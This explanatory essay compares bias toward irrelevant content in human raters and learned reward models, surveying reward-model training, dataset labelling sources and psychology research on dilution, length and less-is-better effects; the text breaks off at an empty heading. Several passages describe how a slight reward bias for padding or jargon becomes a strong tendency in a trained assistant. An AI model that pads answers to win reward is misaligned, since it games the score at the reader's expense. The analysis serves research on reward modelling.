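# Do human raters and learned reward models share biases toward irrelevant content?

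## What is compared, and what it would mean to share a bias

A reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for better answers. Companies that build AI assistants rely on reward models because training a language model requires scoring far more answers than people could read. Traditionally, human raters compare answers, usually two at a time, and developers train the reward model to predict which one the raters would choose.

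Psychologists have shown in many experiments that irrelevant information can change how people answer a question, and raters share this weakness. Other researchers have found that a reward model's score for an answer also changes when someone pads the answer, reformats it or adds needless technical language. The models may have learned some of these biases from people, but the resemblance alone does not establish that, and people and models may not even err in the same direction.

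### From comparisons to a score

The data are preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer the rater preferred. In an influential version of the method, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced many times that number of comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats such labels as judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, not as ground truth.

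To get from comparisons to a score, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed the final layer (the part that predicts the next word) and had the model output one number instead. They then adjusted it so that winning answers scored above losing ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

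$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward margin. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the margin is 1 and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. A margin of 0 gives 50 percent, and a margin of 3 gives 95 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 percent, because the formula uses only the margin.

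Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

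Developers use the finished model in two main ways. They can generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N selection. Or they can train the assistant itself, by reinforcement learning, to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where such training would end up if it worked perfectly:

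$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model would give answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the exponential, a slight bias in the score can become a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose padding adds 0.2 to an answer's score. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the padded answer to the plain one is then 55% instead of 50%, a difference few people would notice. But with β at 0.1, the padded answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to the plain one.

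### Content that should not matter

Irrelevant content is material that should not change the judgment at hand. Psychologists call it nondiagnostic. To identify such content, Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 45 students which facts about a person would help predict, for instance, that person's grades. A fact counted as nondiagnostic only if at least 80 percent of the students rated it as having no value for that prediction. One such fact was that Robert plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month. The same fact would help someone guess how fit Robert is, so whether a fact is irrelevant depends on the task.

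Tetlock and Boettger also checked that readers did not take the irrelevant facts as signs of an average student. This matters because if playing tennis suggested an average student, it would be reasonable to predict grades closer to average.

Suppose a cook asks an AI system how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. A good short answer is "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water." Four changes to this answer would leave the cook no better informed.

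| Change | Text | Where it would be relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant restatement | "So you want roughly ten minutes of boiling, followed by cold water." | Instructions read aloud to someone taking notes |
| Off-topic fact | "The ostrich lays the largest egg of any living bird." | A question about birds |
| Amusing anecdote | "My uncle forgot his on the stove once and found it on the ceiling." | A request for a funny story |
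| Needless jargon | "Maintain immersion at 100 °C for approximately 600 seconds to coagulate the yolk proteins, then quench." | A food science exam |

The first three texts would follow the original answer, while the jargon would replace it. Education researchers call additions like the anecdote "seductive details".

It is hard to write such variants without also changing the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. One example answers a question about the health benefits of exercise. The padded version mentions 30 minutes of activity a day and the stress hormone cortisol, neither of which is in the short version, and some readers would count those as information. The vague version drops a specific claim about visceral fat and diabetes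 risk, so a judge who marks it down is responding to a real loss of content.

Length needs particular care, because longer answers are often longer for a good reason. If the egg answer added that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so the egg needs more time there, it would be longer and, for some cooks, better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how a simple correlation between length and marks can mislead. Lin prompted six general language models to grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Within a question, longer answers got higher marks, with a typical rank correlation between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge. Yet one group of AI writers gave answers 2.3 times as long as another group's, and the two groups' average marks were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Longer answers to the same question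 did better because they covered more of what the examiners wanted.

Lin's judges worked from scoring guides, usually with an official answer. A rater who picks the better of two answers on general impression has much less guidance, so Lin's result does not rule out a length bias in raters. It does mean that a link between length and ratings, such as the one Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, is not enough to establish one.

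Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone cannot reveal which features matter. They define a feature as spurious when an answer's expected true quality does not depend on it, with the prompt and the answer's other features held fixed. Many different scoring rules fit the same set of comparisons, and some of them give credit to a spurious feature, so someone has to supply the standard of relevance from outside the data.

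In the instructions for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling and does not repeat information from the question. A contractor who marks down padding is correctly applying that standard. A lower rating for a padded answer therefore has at least two possible explanations, a bias or a fair penalty for wasting the reader's time.

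### Direction, size and cause

Raters and reward models could share a bias in three senses. Adding irrelevant content might shift their judgments in the same direction, it might shift them by the same amount, or the bias in one might come from the bias in the other. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

The direction of the bias comes first because two well-known human tendencies have opposite effects. In the dilution effect, irrelevant information makes a judgment less extreme. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* suggests that people may be averaging when they should not. If a rater values the egg answer at 8 out of 10, treats the ostrich as a neutral 5 and averages the two, the padded answer gets 6.5. Under the length heuristic, people treat a longer message as a better one, so the padded answer would get more than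 8.

Dilution and the length heuristic both raise the score of a padded bad answer. If the plain version deserves a 2, for example, averaging in a neutral 5 lifts it to 3.5. An experiment that pads only poor answers therefore cannot distinguish dilution from a preference for length. One that pads good and poor answers alike and reports a single average may show no effect, because dilution raises poor answers' scores and lowers good ones'. A reward model that scores good answers higher when they are padded has a bias other than the dilution effect.

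Comparing the sizes of two biases requires a common unit. Reward scores have no natural scale, so the obvious unit is how often each side prefers the padded answer. If raters choose the padded egg answer in 55 of 100 pairs and a reward model scores it higher in 90, both favour padding, but the model's bias is far stronger. This count ignores how strong the preference is within each pair. A model that favours padding slightly in every pair would count as 100 percent biased, while one that favours it heavily in half of them would look neutral. The heavy preference could matter more for training an assistant, because the formula for the trained assistant depends on how large the differences in reward are.

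Cause is the hardest to establish. The simplest explanation is that raters favor padding and the reward model learns this from their labels, but a model can also acquire a bias that no rater had. Imagine 100 pairs in which the longer answer wins 65 times, always because it contains more useful information. Length and useful information then both predict the label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training uses only the label, not the reasons for the choice, and that models trained this way tend to pick up surface correlations. The fitted model may therefore reward length itself and give a high score to an answer full of empty sentences, even though every rater in the data would have rejected it.

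*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces dilution in human judgment partly to the rules of everyday conversation, under which listeners assume that what they are told is relevant. A reward model could learn the results of that assumption from human labels, but this would not show that anything like the assumption operates inside the model.

### Two judges with different tasks

A human rater usually sees both answers together, while most reward models score each answer alone and the scores are then subtracted. The experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues followed this pattern. The restatement is easy to spot next to the plain egg answer. That contrast is missing when the padded answer is read alone, so some of the gap between people and models could come from the format of the task.

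Both humans and models can judge candidates singly or by comparison. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with models that score pictures, distinguishes pointwise models, which rate one candidate alone, from pairwise models, which compare two. An LLM judge that picks the better of two answers works pairwise, much as a rater does. But Ouyang and colleagues' contractors gave each answer a separate grade from 1 to 7 before they ranked the set. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, each student saw only one version of a description, with or without the irrelevant facts. In this respect, the classic evidence on dilution comes from a task closer to the reward model's than to the rater's.

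The labels used to train a reward model may not all come from people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, published a widely used training set of 81,973 preference pairs and listed the source of each part. People labelled 13,930 of the pairs (17 percent), the language model GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and ArmoRM, itself a reward model, labelled the remaining 59,539. Few of the human labels are ordinary choices between two answers. About half concern safety and follow the rule that refusing a harmful request is better than complying with it. The rest come from helpfulness scores given to individual answers.

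Bharadwaj and colleagues later studied four reward models trained on a slightly trimmed version of the same collection. They describe its winning answers as "human-chosen", which is wrong for most of the pairs. If these models favour jargon or padding, the preference could have come from GPT-4 or ArmoRM, and only indirectly from people.

Newer collections rely even more on models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators took part in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs, and their labels were used to check the reward model and guide the LLM judges. The much larger second stage used no human annotation.

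Cost explains much of this. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled pair costs about 1.30 US dollars, while a pair that language models both write and label costs one to two cents. Model labels also often differ from human ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an LLM judge relabelled 155,577 pairs that people had already judged, and it matched the human choice 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

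## Experiments on the dilution effect in people

In experiments around 1980, people who learned that a student studied 31 hours a week expected him to have high grades. People who also learned how many plants he kept expected grades closer to average. Likewise, people expected a student who studied three hours a week to do badly, but not as badly if they also learned about his plants. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this pattern, now known as the dilution effect, in *Cognitive Psychology* in 1981.

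### Predicting grades and child abuse

The 1981 experiments, and a follow-up that Zukier published a year later, compared people who read only useful facts, which psychologists call diagnostic, with people who read the same facts mixed with irrelevant ones. Besides grades, some participants judged whether a man was likely to be a child abuser. *The Dilution Effect* (Manoel, 2010) reports that they thought a man with a drinking problem was less like the typical child abuser if he was also missing two fingers on his left hand.

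Tetlock and Boettger followed the 1981 procedure in their pretest to find irrelevant facts. Because facts that are irrelevant individually might be relevant together, they also showed the selected facts as a set to 15 other students, who saw no reason to expect anything unusual.

The main experiment had 160 students. Some learned only how long Robert studied. Others also read, for example, that he was cheerful and that his friends thought him honest. Two more groups read additional facts relevant to his grades, which either supported or contradicted the first impression. Half of the students were promised anonymity, while the other half expected to explain themselves in a taped interview afterwards. The table shows how extreme the average prediction was, measured as its distance from the neutral point, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for the possible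 child abuser.

| What the students read | Grades, anonymous | Grades, interview expected | Child abuse, anonymous | Child abuse, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus contradicting facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plus supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved the anonymous students' judgments 45 percent of the way to neutral in the grade task and 38 percent in the child abuse task. The test statistics for the grade task imply a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of this kind, but each average in that comparison came from only 20 students.

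In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade task with 796 people in a preregistered study and found no evidence of dilution. If half of these people saw the irrelevant facts, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the 1989 figure. The textbook example of dilution may therefore be much weaker than it looked, or absent. Highhouse and colleagues concluded that the effect is less robust than its supporters had claimed, although their result concerns only grade predictions.

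### Multiplying evidence or averaging it

Dilution counts as an error only if there is a correct answer to compare it with. For probabilities, Bayes' rule provides one:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

H is a hypothesis, such as "Robert has high grades", and E is a new piece of evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable E would be if H were true with how probable it would be if H were false. If good and bad students are equally likely to keep plants, the ratio is 1, so learning that Robert keeps plants should not change how likely we think H is, and neither should learning a hundred such facts.

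It is hard to be sure that a fact about a person has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, but anyone can calculate the ratio for a draw of coloured beads. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that Shanteau published in 1975. One box held 70 percent white beads and 30 percent red, and another held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each bead back, and participants estimated the chance that the beads came from the mostly white box.

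| Beads drawn so far | Correct answer | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White, white | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| White, white, white, red | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| White, white, white, red, white, red | 84.5% | 60.6% |

The correct answers assume that both boxes were equally likely at the start. A white bead followed by a red one does not change these answers, because that sequence has a probability of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) whichever box it comes from, but the participants' confidence still dropped.

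People would behave this way if they averaged evidence instead of multiplying it. Under an averaging rule, each piece of information i suggests a value $s_i$ and has a weight $w_i$, and the judgment J is the weighted mean:

$$J = \frac{w_0 s_0 + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n}{w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $s_0$ is the opinion someone starts with. If someone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with weight 1, and sees two favourable cues at 90, each with weight 1, the judgment is 230 / 3, or 76.7. Adding three neutral cues at 50, each with weight 0.5, raises the weighted total to 305 and the sum of the weights to 4.5, so the judgment falls to 67.8. The neutral cues aren't unfavourable, but they make up a third of the total weight and pull the average toward 50.

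The rule fits the bead results closely. The first neutral pair moved the estimate toward 50 percent, from 69.3 to 64.0. If the second pair had the same weight, the final estimate should have been 61.0, and it was 60.6. However, each neutral pair ended with a red bead, so people who simply gave too much weight to the latest bead would also have become less confident.

Averaging also means that mildly favourable evidence can lower a judgment. In the example above, another cue at 60 with weight 1 would lower the judgment from 76.7 to 72.5, even though 60 is better than the starting opinion. Under Bayes' rule, evidence in favour of a hypothesis always raises its probability. The news report *Too much information* (2012) covers research by Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz that found this lowering effect in judgments of music bundles, hotel advertisements and scholarships, among other things. People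 judged a package with a small extra as worth less than the main item alone, but those who put such packages together did not expect this and added the extras.

The same mechanism could be dangerous in drug advertising. American regulations require television commercials for drugs to list side effects, and the lists mix serious ones, such as strokes and heart attacks, with minor ones, such as headaches and a dry mouth. *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that adding the minor effects made people rate the overall side effects as less severe. Adding a headache to the list should instead make a drug look slightly worse, because a headache is still a harm.

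Averaging does not explain everything, however. Hotaling and colleagues had 19 students sort faces into two families. They made each face by blending photographs of the two family heads, with the top and bottom halves blended separately so that one half could be strong evidence for a family and the other weak. The evidence involved no language. Students were often less accurate with a strong half and a weak half than with the strong half alone, especially when the halves were set apart on the screen. But they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, which averaging does not explain, because the average of two equally weak pieces of evidence should be no stronger than either.

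The researchers proposed that people sample a face repeatedly, looking at the top, the bottom or the whole, and that each sample moves them a small step towards one family until they reach a threshold. Dilution would then arise because looking at the weak half takes attention away from the strong half, whereas a sample of the whole face combines the evidence from both.

*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* attributes the effect to errors in judging the relevant evidence alone. Its participants estimated likelihood ratios for simple visual patterns, so each judgment could be compared with the correct value as well as with the other judgments. People overestimated the relevant evidence when it stood alone and judged the mixed evidence about right, so adding the irrelevant item made their estimates more accurate. This explanation does not fit the bead results, where the first estimate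 of 69.3 percent was already too low and the later ones were worse.

### Similarity, conversation and one-sided search

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley proposed that the dilution effect comes from judging by similarity. When people predict whether a man is a child abuser, they may judge how much he resembles their picture of one. Shared features increase the resemblance and unshared features reduce it. Missing fingers are not part of the picture, so they make the man a poorer match even though they are not evidence of how he behaves.

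If this is right, an irrelevant fact that is typical of the category should strengthen the prediction. Peters and Rothbart (2000) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. The added facts could weaken the prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical they were of the category. A simple averaging rule cannot produce the strengthening, because averaging in a neutral value can only pull a judgment towards the middle.

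Not all the evidence supports the similarity explanation. In a Chinese-language experiment with 78 participants, typical but irrelevant facts also diluted judgments, and only atypical irrelevant facts had no effect. Each of the five groups had only about 16 people, so the conflict may be partly noise. The bead results are a bigger problem for the explanation. After six draws, the sample was 67 percent white, close to the 70 percent in the mostly white box. That sample resembles the box more than two white beads do, so people judging by resemblance should have become more confident, but participants became less confident.

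A third possibility is that participants behave sensibly and the experiment misleads them. If they assume, as people do in conversation, that what they are told is relevant, they will reason that the experimenter mentioned tennis for a purpose. Tetlock and Boettger conceded that dilution could be a rational response, but suggested that someone who reads about methane storms on Jupiter while predicting a student's grades will hardly look for a connection and may begin to doubt the source's sanity. On this view, the ostrich fact in the egg answer might do less damage than an irrelevant detail closer to the topic.

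*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports the main evidence for this explanation. Participants read positive or negative information about a product, with or without irrelevant additions. Half were first warned that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. The usual dilution appeared only among participants who had not been warned.

Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ran three experiments with 259 people and instructed some of them to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information. Unlike the warning, this instruction did not reduce dilution, even though both implied that some of the information didn't matter. The effect went away only when participants actively removed the irrelevant items before judging. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, likewise found that irrelevant product facts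 weakened people's belief in a benefit even after they had acknowledged that the facts were irrelevant.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep participants from treating the evidence as something the experimenter was telling them. Participants read a simplified version of a real assault case from Paris and estimated the chance that the defendant was guilty before and after reading further statements. The relevant statement described threats he had made over drugs. The irrelevant one was that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. Some participants read statements attributed to named witnesses, while others read them with no source given.

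Among the 185 people in the analysis, the threats alone raised estimates of guilt by 9.3 points without witnesses and 7.4 points with them. When the strides and the clothes were included, estimates rose by 4.8 points without witnesses and fell by 1.4 points with them. Dilution therefore still occurred when witnesses were the speakers, but this result is not decisive. The witness who supplied the irrelevant statement was always unreliable, which might itself have lowered confidence. Participants could also still assume that whoever wrote the summary had chosen the testimony for a reason.

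In a second study, 100 people estimated how a jury would react. The irrelevant statement diluted their estimates, from 71.6 to 63.8, when an unreliable witness gave it, but not when a reliable witness did. In the version where the reliable witness gave it, however, the unreliable witness had described the threats, and estimates of guilt had gone down instead of up, so there was little effect to dilute.

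Meyvis and Janiszewski prefer an explanation that doesn't depend on conversation or resemblance. Someone who wants a toothpaste to prevent cavities looks for evidence that it does. They sort each fact by whether it confirms this benefit, so irrelevant facts are grouped with unfavorable ones and weaken belief as if they were mildly unfavorable. Consistent with this, the effect depended on whether people had the desired benefit in mind as they processed the information.

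None of these explanations covers all the results. Averaging works best for the experiments with beads and bundles, while the results with facts about people seem to involve some judgment of fit as well. The conversational rule probably contributes in some experiments, but it is hard to see how it could explain the results with faces, or with people who have just agreed that a fact is irrelevant.

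### What makes people more or less prone to it

Irrelevant facts had a larger effect on students who expected to defend their judgments in an interview than on anonymous students. In the table above, these facts moved the interview group's judgments 82 percent of the way back to neutral in both tasks, about twice the percentage for the anonymous group.

This happened because the students expecting an interview tried harder to use every fact, not because they were more cautious in general. With only the relevant facts, the two groups made similarly extreme predictions, and when the additional facts were supportive, the students expecting an interview made more extreme predictions than the others. Tetlock and Boettger had the students write down their thoughts, and some found inventive ways to connect details about Robert to his grades. One student took the fact that he had never dated anyone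 for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and hence of poor grades. Another concluded from his occasional sport that he had a lot of energy, which would help him study.

Trained coders rated these notes for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Among students who had read irrelevant facts about Robert, the average was 2.10 for those who expected an interview and 1.50 for those who did not. Students who wrote more complex notes tended to make milder predictions. Controlling for complexity reduced the link between accountability and mild predictions from −0.36 to −0.21, so elaborate thinking may explain part of the link but is unlikely to explain all of it. This finding is relevant to rating schemes that ask people to justify their choices.

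Kemmelmeier had people remove the irrelevant material, which is a stronger measure than noticing it. If people had only mistaken the irrelevant facts for relevant ones, sorting them mentally should have been enough. It was not, which suggests that information keeps influencing a judgment for as long as it is in view. This also fits the repeated-sampling idea from the face experiment.

There is some evidence that considering the opposite conclusion also reduces dilution. A second experiment in the Chinese typicality study compared six ways of approaching a judgment, including having to explain it to others, trying to be unbiased, and thinking about why the opposite conclusion might be true. Only the last eliminated dilution. The researchers thought that the opposite conclusion gave people a second reference point for correcting their judgment. The result also fits Meyvis and Janiszewski's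 explanation fairly well, since a person who asks whether tennis is evidence of bad grades will notice that it isn't evidence of those either.

Experience seems to reduce the dilution effect. Manoel cites work by Shelton from 1999 in which auditors judged a mixture of relevant and irrelevant financial information. Auditors with at least three years in the job appeared to resist dilution, but less experienced auditors did not. Manoel found the same difference between expert and novice consumers in his own online experiment, with 60 people and eight products. However, this was a small master's project, and it compared existing experts and novices, who may also have differed in other ways.

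Dilution also depends on the amount of relevant evidence. In two experiments with mock jurors, irrelevant details about a defendant's character diluted judgments of guilt when the case contained little relevant evidence, but not when it contained plenty. Averaging predicts a difference of this sort. In the earlier example, three neutral cues lowered the judgment by 8.9 points when there were two cues at 90. With ten cues at 90, they lower it by only 4.4 points, from 86.4 to 82.0. If answers work like court cases, a sentence of padding should lower the rating of a long, substantial answer less than that of a short one.

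### Products and moral character

The largest body of recent data concerns moral judgment. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which 2,535 participants judged the character of people described as morally good or bad. Irrelevant details made both kinds of judgment less extreme. The effect was more robust for people described as bad, and the researchers ruled out the explanation that the details merely made these people seem more human. Because they had so many participants, these studies support dilution better than the early grade experiments do, and they make it hard to treat the failed replication as conclusive.

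Irrelevant information sometimes has the reverse effect on product judgments, making people like a product more. Manoel gives the example of Alberto Natural Silk Shampoo, which contained silk and carried the slogan "We put silk in a bottle", although a company spokesman admitted that the silk did nothing for hair. Marketing researchers found in 1994 that buyers can prefer a brand with a useless distinguishing feature to the same brand without it. People who don't know what silk does may infer that it is useful. Consistent with this, Manoel found that vague and abstract irrelevant facts could raise novices' opinions of a product, while concrete ones lowered them.

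*Positively useless* describes another exception, in online shopping. Adding an irrelevant one-star review to a set of positive reviews increased people's preference for the product, but adding an irrelevant five-star review did not. The one-star review made shoppers more confident that they had complete information about the product. So irrelevant material can make something look better when readers fail to recognise it as irrelevant, or when its presence reassures them. Needless jargon could plausibly make an answer look better because readers don't recognise it as irrelevant.

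In nearly all of these tasks, people judge a person or a product, not the quality of a written answer. A superfluous sentence in a description of Robert doesn't change his grades, but a superfluous sentence in an answer is a defect in what the rater is judging. Bundles of goods are a closer parallel, because the added item is also part of what people evaluate.

### Judging one at a time or side by side

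Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, studied additions of this kind using sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. According to the summary *Less-is-better effect*, the larger set had 40 pieces, nine of them broken. The broken pieces can be thrown away, so the larger set is worth at least as much as the smaller one. Yet people who saw only the smaller set were willing to pay more than people who saw only the larger one. People who saw both sets were willing to pay more for the larger one.

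Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call the two situations separate and joint evaluation, and argue that every judgment is one of these or a combination of both. Separate evaluation of the dinnerware looks like averaging, because all the pieces in one set are good, compared with 78 percent in the other. Joint evaluation looks more like counting the good pieces.

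The other experiments included no poor items, so averaging does not fully explain these results either. In one, 69 students said what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the larger amount and $2.26 for the smaller. Those who saw both offered $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. In another experiment, 83 students rated the generosity of a friend who had given them either a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost up to $500, or a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost up to $50. The scarf scored 5.63 out of 6 and the coat 5.00.

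Hsee's explanation is that people judging something on its own rely on what is easy to evaluate, even if something else matters more. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see that a cup is half empty or overflowing. A second serving gives them something to compare the amount with. Something similar might apply to answers, since a reader who sees only one may not know whether it leaves anything out but can easily tell if it is wordy.

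Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the experiments with 403 people in a preregistered study, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, with the 1998 figure before the 2023 one.

| Experiment | Preference for the smaller option, judged alone | Preference for the larger option, side by side |
|---|---|---|
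| Scarf and coat | 0.70, then 0.99 | Not tested |
| Ice cream | 0.74, then 0.32 | 0.92, then 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97, then 0.76 | 0.37, then 0.09 |

The surprising part of the result replicated, but the obvious part was weak, and for the dinnerware the range of plausible values (−0.05 to 0.23) included zero. The two side-by-side figures in each cell use slightly different measures, so the size of the decline is uncertain. At a 2025 meeting of SIPS, a society for improving psychological research, the talk *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* concluded that Hsee's proposed mechanism may be wrong.

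The broken plates lowered the value of a set when people saw it by itself, but did not measurably lower it when they saw the smaller set beside it. A rater who compares a padded answer with a plain one also sees both options together, so preference pairs might contain less dilution than the classic experiments suggest.

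## Experiments on length, ease of reading and interesting detail

Padding can make a good answer look worse through dilution, but other reactions also affect ratings. People often take length as a sign of quality, and they respond to how easy a text is to read and how entertaining it is. Psychologists have mostly studied these reactions by recording whether readers changed their opinion, believed a statement, thought the writer intelligent or remembered the lesson. Rating an answer's quality is a slightly different task, so these results apply only indirectly to padded answers.

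### Length and the number of arguments

Petty and Cacioppo tested in 1984 whether people judge a proposal simply by counting the arguments for it. According to a Japanese summary, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), 168 university students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam. Some learned that the exam would start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The message contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. The students then rated the proposal on scales such as wise to foolish.

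When the exam was ten years away, nine arguments persuaded students more than three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. When it was a year away, quality mattered. Extra strong arguments still helped, but nine weak arguments persuaded these students less than three weak ones. They were apparently reading the arguments, and each weak one gave them something else to object to. Similarly, experiments in *The paradox of argument strength* found that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made messages about railways and health checks less persuasive, roughly as expected if people average the strength of the arguments.

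Tormala and Petty (2007) take the 1984 result to mean that even large amounts of specious information can persuade people who are not thinking carefully. Other experiments fit less well. Chaiken (1980) found that six arguments persuaded involved readers more than two did, which is easy to accept because six real arguments make a better case. But uninvolved readers ignored the number of arguments and went by how likeable the speaker was. This conflicts with Petty and Cacioppo, unless people who aren't paying attention use whichever cue is easiest to use.

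*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a 1987 study in which students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality. The researchers made some students feel involved by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant effect. The suggested explanation, that talk of an exam made everyone read carefully, is plausible but was proposed after the results were known.

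Researchers have also objected to the design of these experiments. Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if people told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) explains, this makes it hard to disprove the claim that careful readers respond to strength. If they did not, a researcher could always conclude that the arguments were the wrong ones. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005) point out in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion* that the arguments in earlier studies were usually harder to process than the simple cues and came at a different point in the sequence. Careful readers may therefore differ from careless ones mainly in how much difficult material they are willing to work through.

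Nine arguments usually contain more substance than three, so counting them is not obviously a mistake. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) came closer to testing padding by keeping the number of arguments at three and changing only the wording. They expected some readers to follow the rule that "length implies strength", which people might learn because good cases often do take longer to make.

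In a first session, 120 students each had two minutes to list facts about environmental protection and another two to list things they had done about it. Wood and colleagues used the number of items to measure how much each student could recall. A week or two later, the students read an invented interview with a biology student who did not much favour protecting the environment. The interview's long version used about twice as many words as the short one to give essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated the two as similarly strong and easy to follow.

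The table gives averages on 15-point scales, with the long version first. Each average gives equal weight to the interviews with strong arguments and those with weak arguments. Higher opinion scores mean the interview persuaded readers more.

| Readers' knowledge of the topic | Opinion | Quality of the message | Expertise of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4, 3.9 | 8.7, 8.2 | 9.5, 9.6 |
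| Medium | 4.1, 3.9 | 8.1, 8.3 | 9.9, 9.4 |
| High | 3.5, 3.4 | 8.7, 7.3 | 10.4, 8.2 |

Extra words changed the opinions of students who knew little about the topic and hardly affected the others. This is the standard evidence for the length heuristic, but each row has only about 40 people, and the test of whether length affected the three groups differently was not significant. The experiment shows that longer messages persuaded uninformed readers, but it does not firmly show that informed readers are immune.

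The other two columns matter more for ratings of AI answers, because a rater can judge an answer without being persuaded by it. Length had no statistically significant effect on students' ratings of the message, which combined how strong, careful, fair and convincing it was. But length did raise their ratings of the speaker's expertise. In the table, that increase comes almost entirely from readers with medium or high knowledge, whose opinions length did not change. A knowledgeable rater might therefore be unpersuaded by a long answer and still think its author knows a lot.

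Readers seem to stop relying on length when the outcome affects them and when they know enough to check what they are reading. Neither condition reliably holds for raters. Professional raters have instructions to follow and a reason to be careful, but they may have to judge answers about tax law and tropical fish on the same day. If they use length as a heuristic, their preference for padding should be strongest on the subjects they know least about.

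More recent data reveal little about the size of the effect outside the laboratory. In *More than scientists*, viewers of climate change messages found longer ones more motivating, but length and the other wording features analyzed together explained only 3 percent of the variation in each viewer's responses. Characteristics of the person delivering the message explained over 21 percent. The analysis was exploratory, and the longer messages may also have contained more information.

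### Ease of reading

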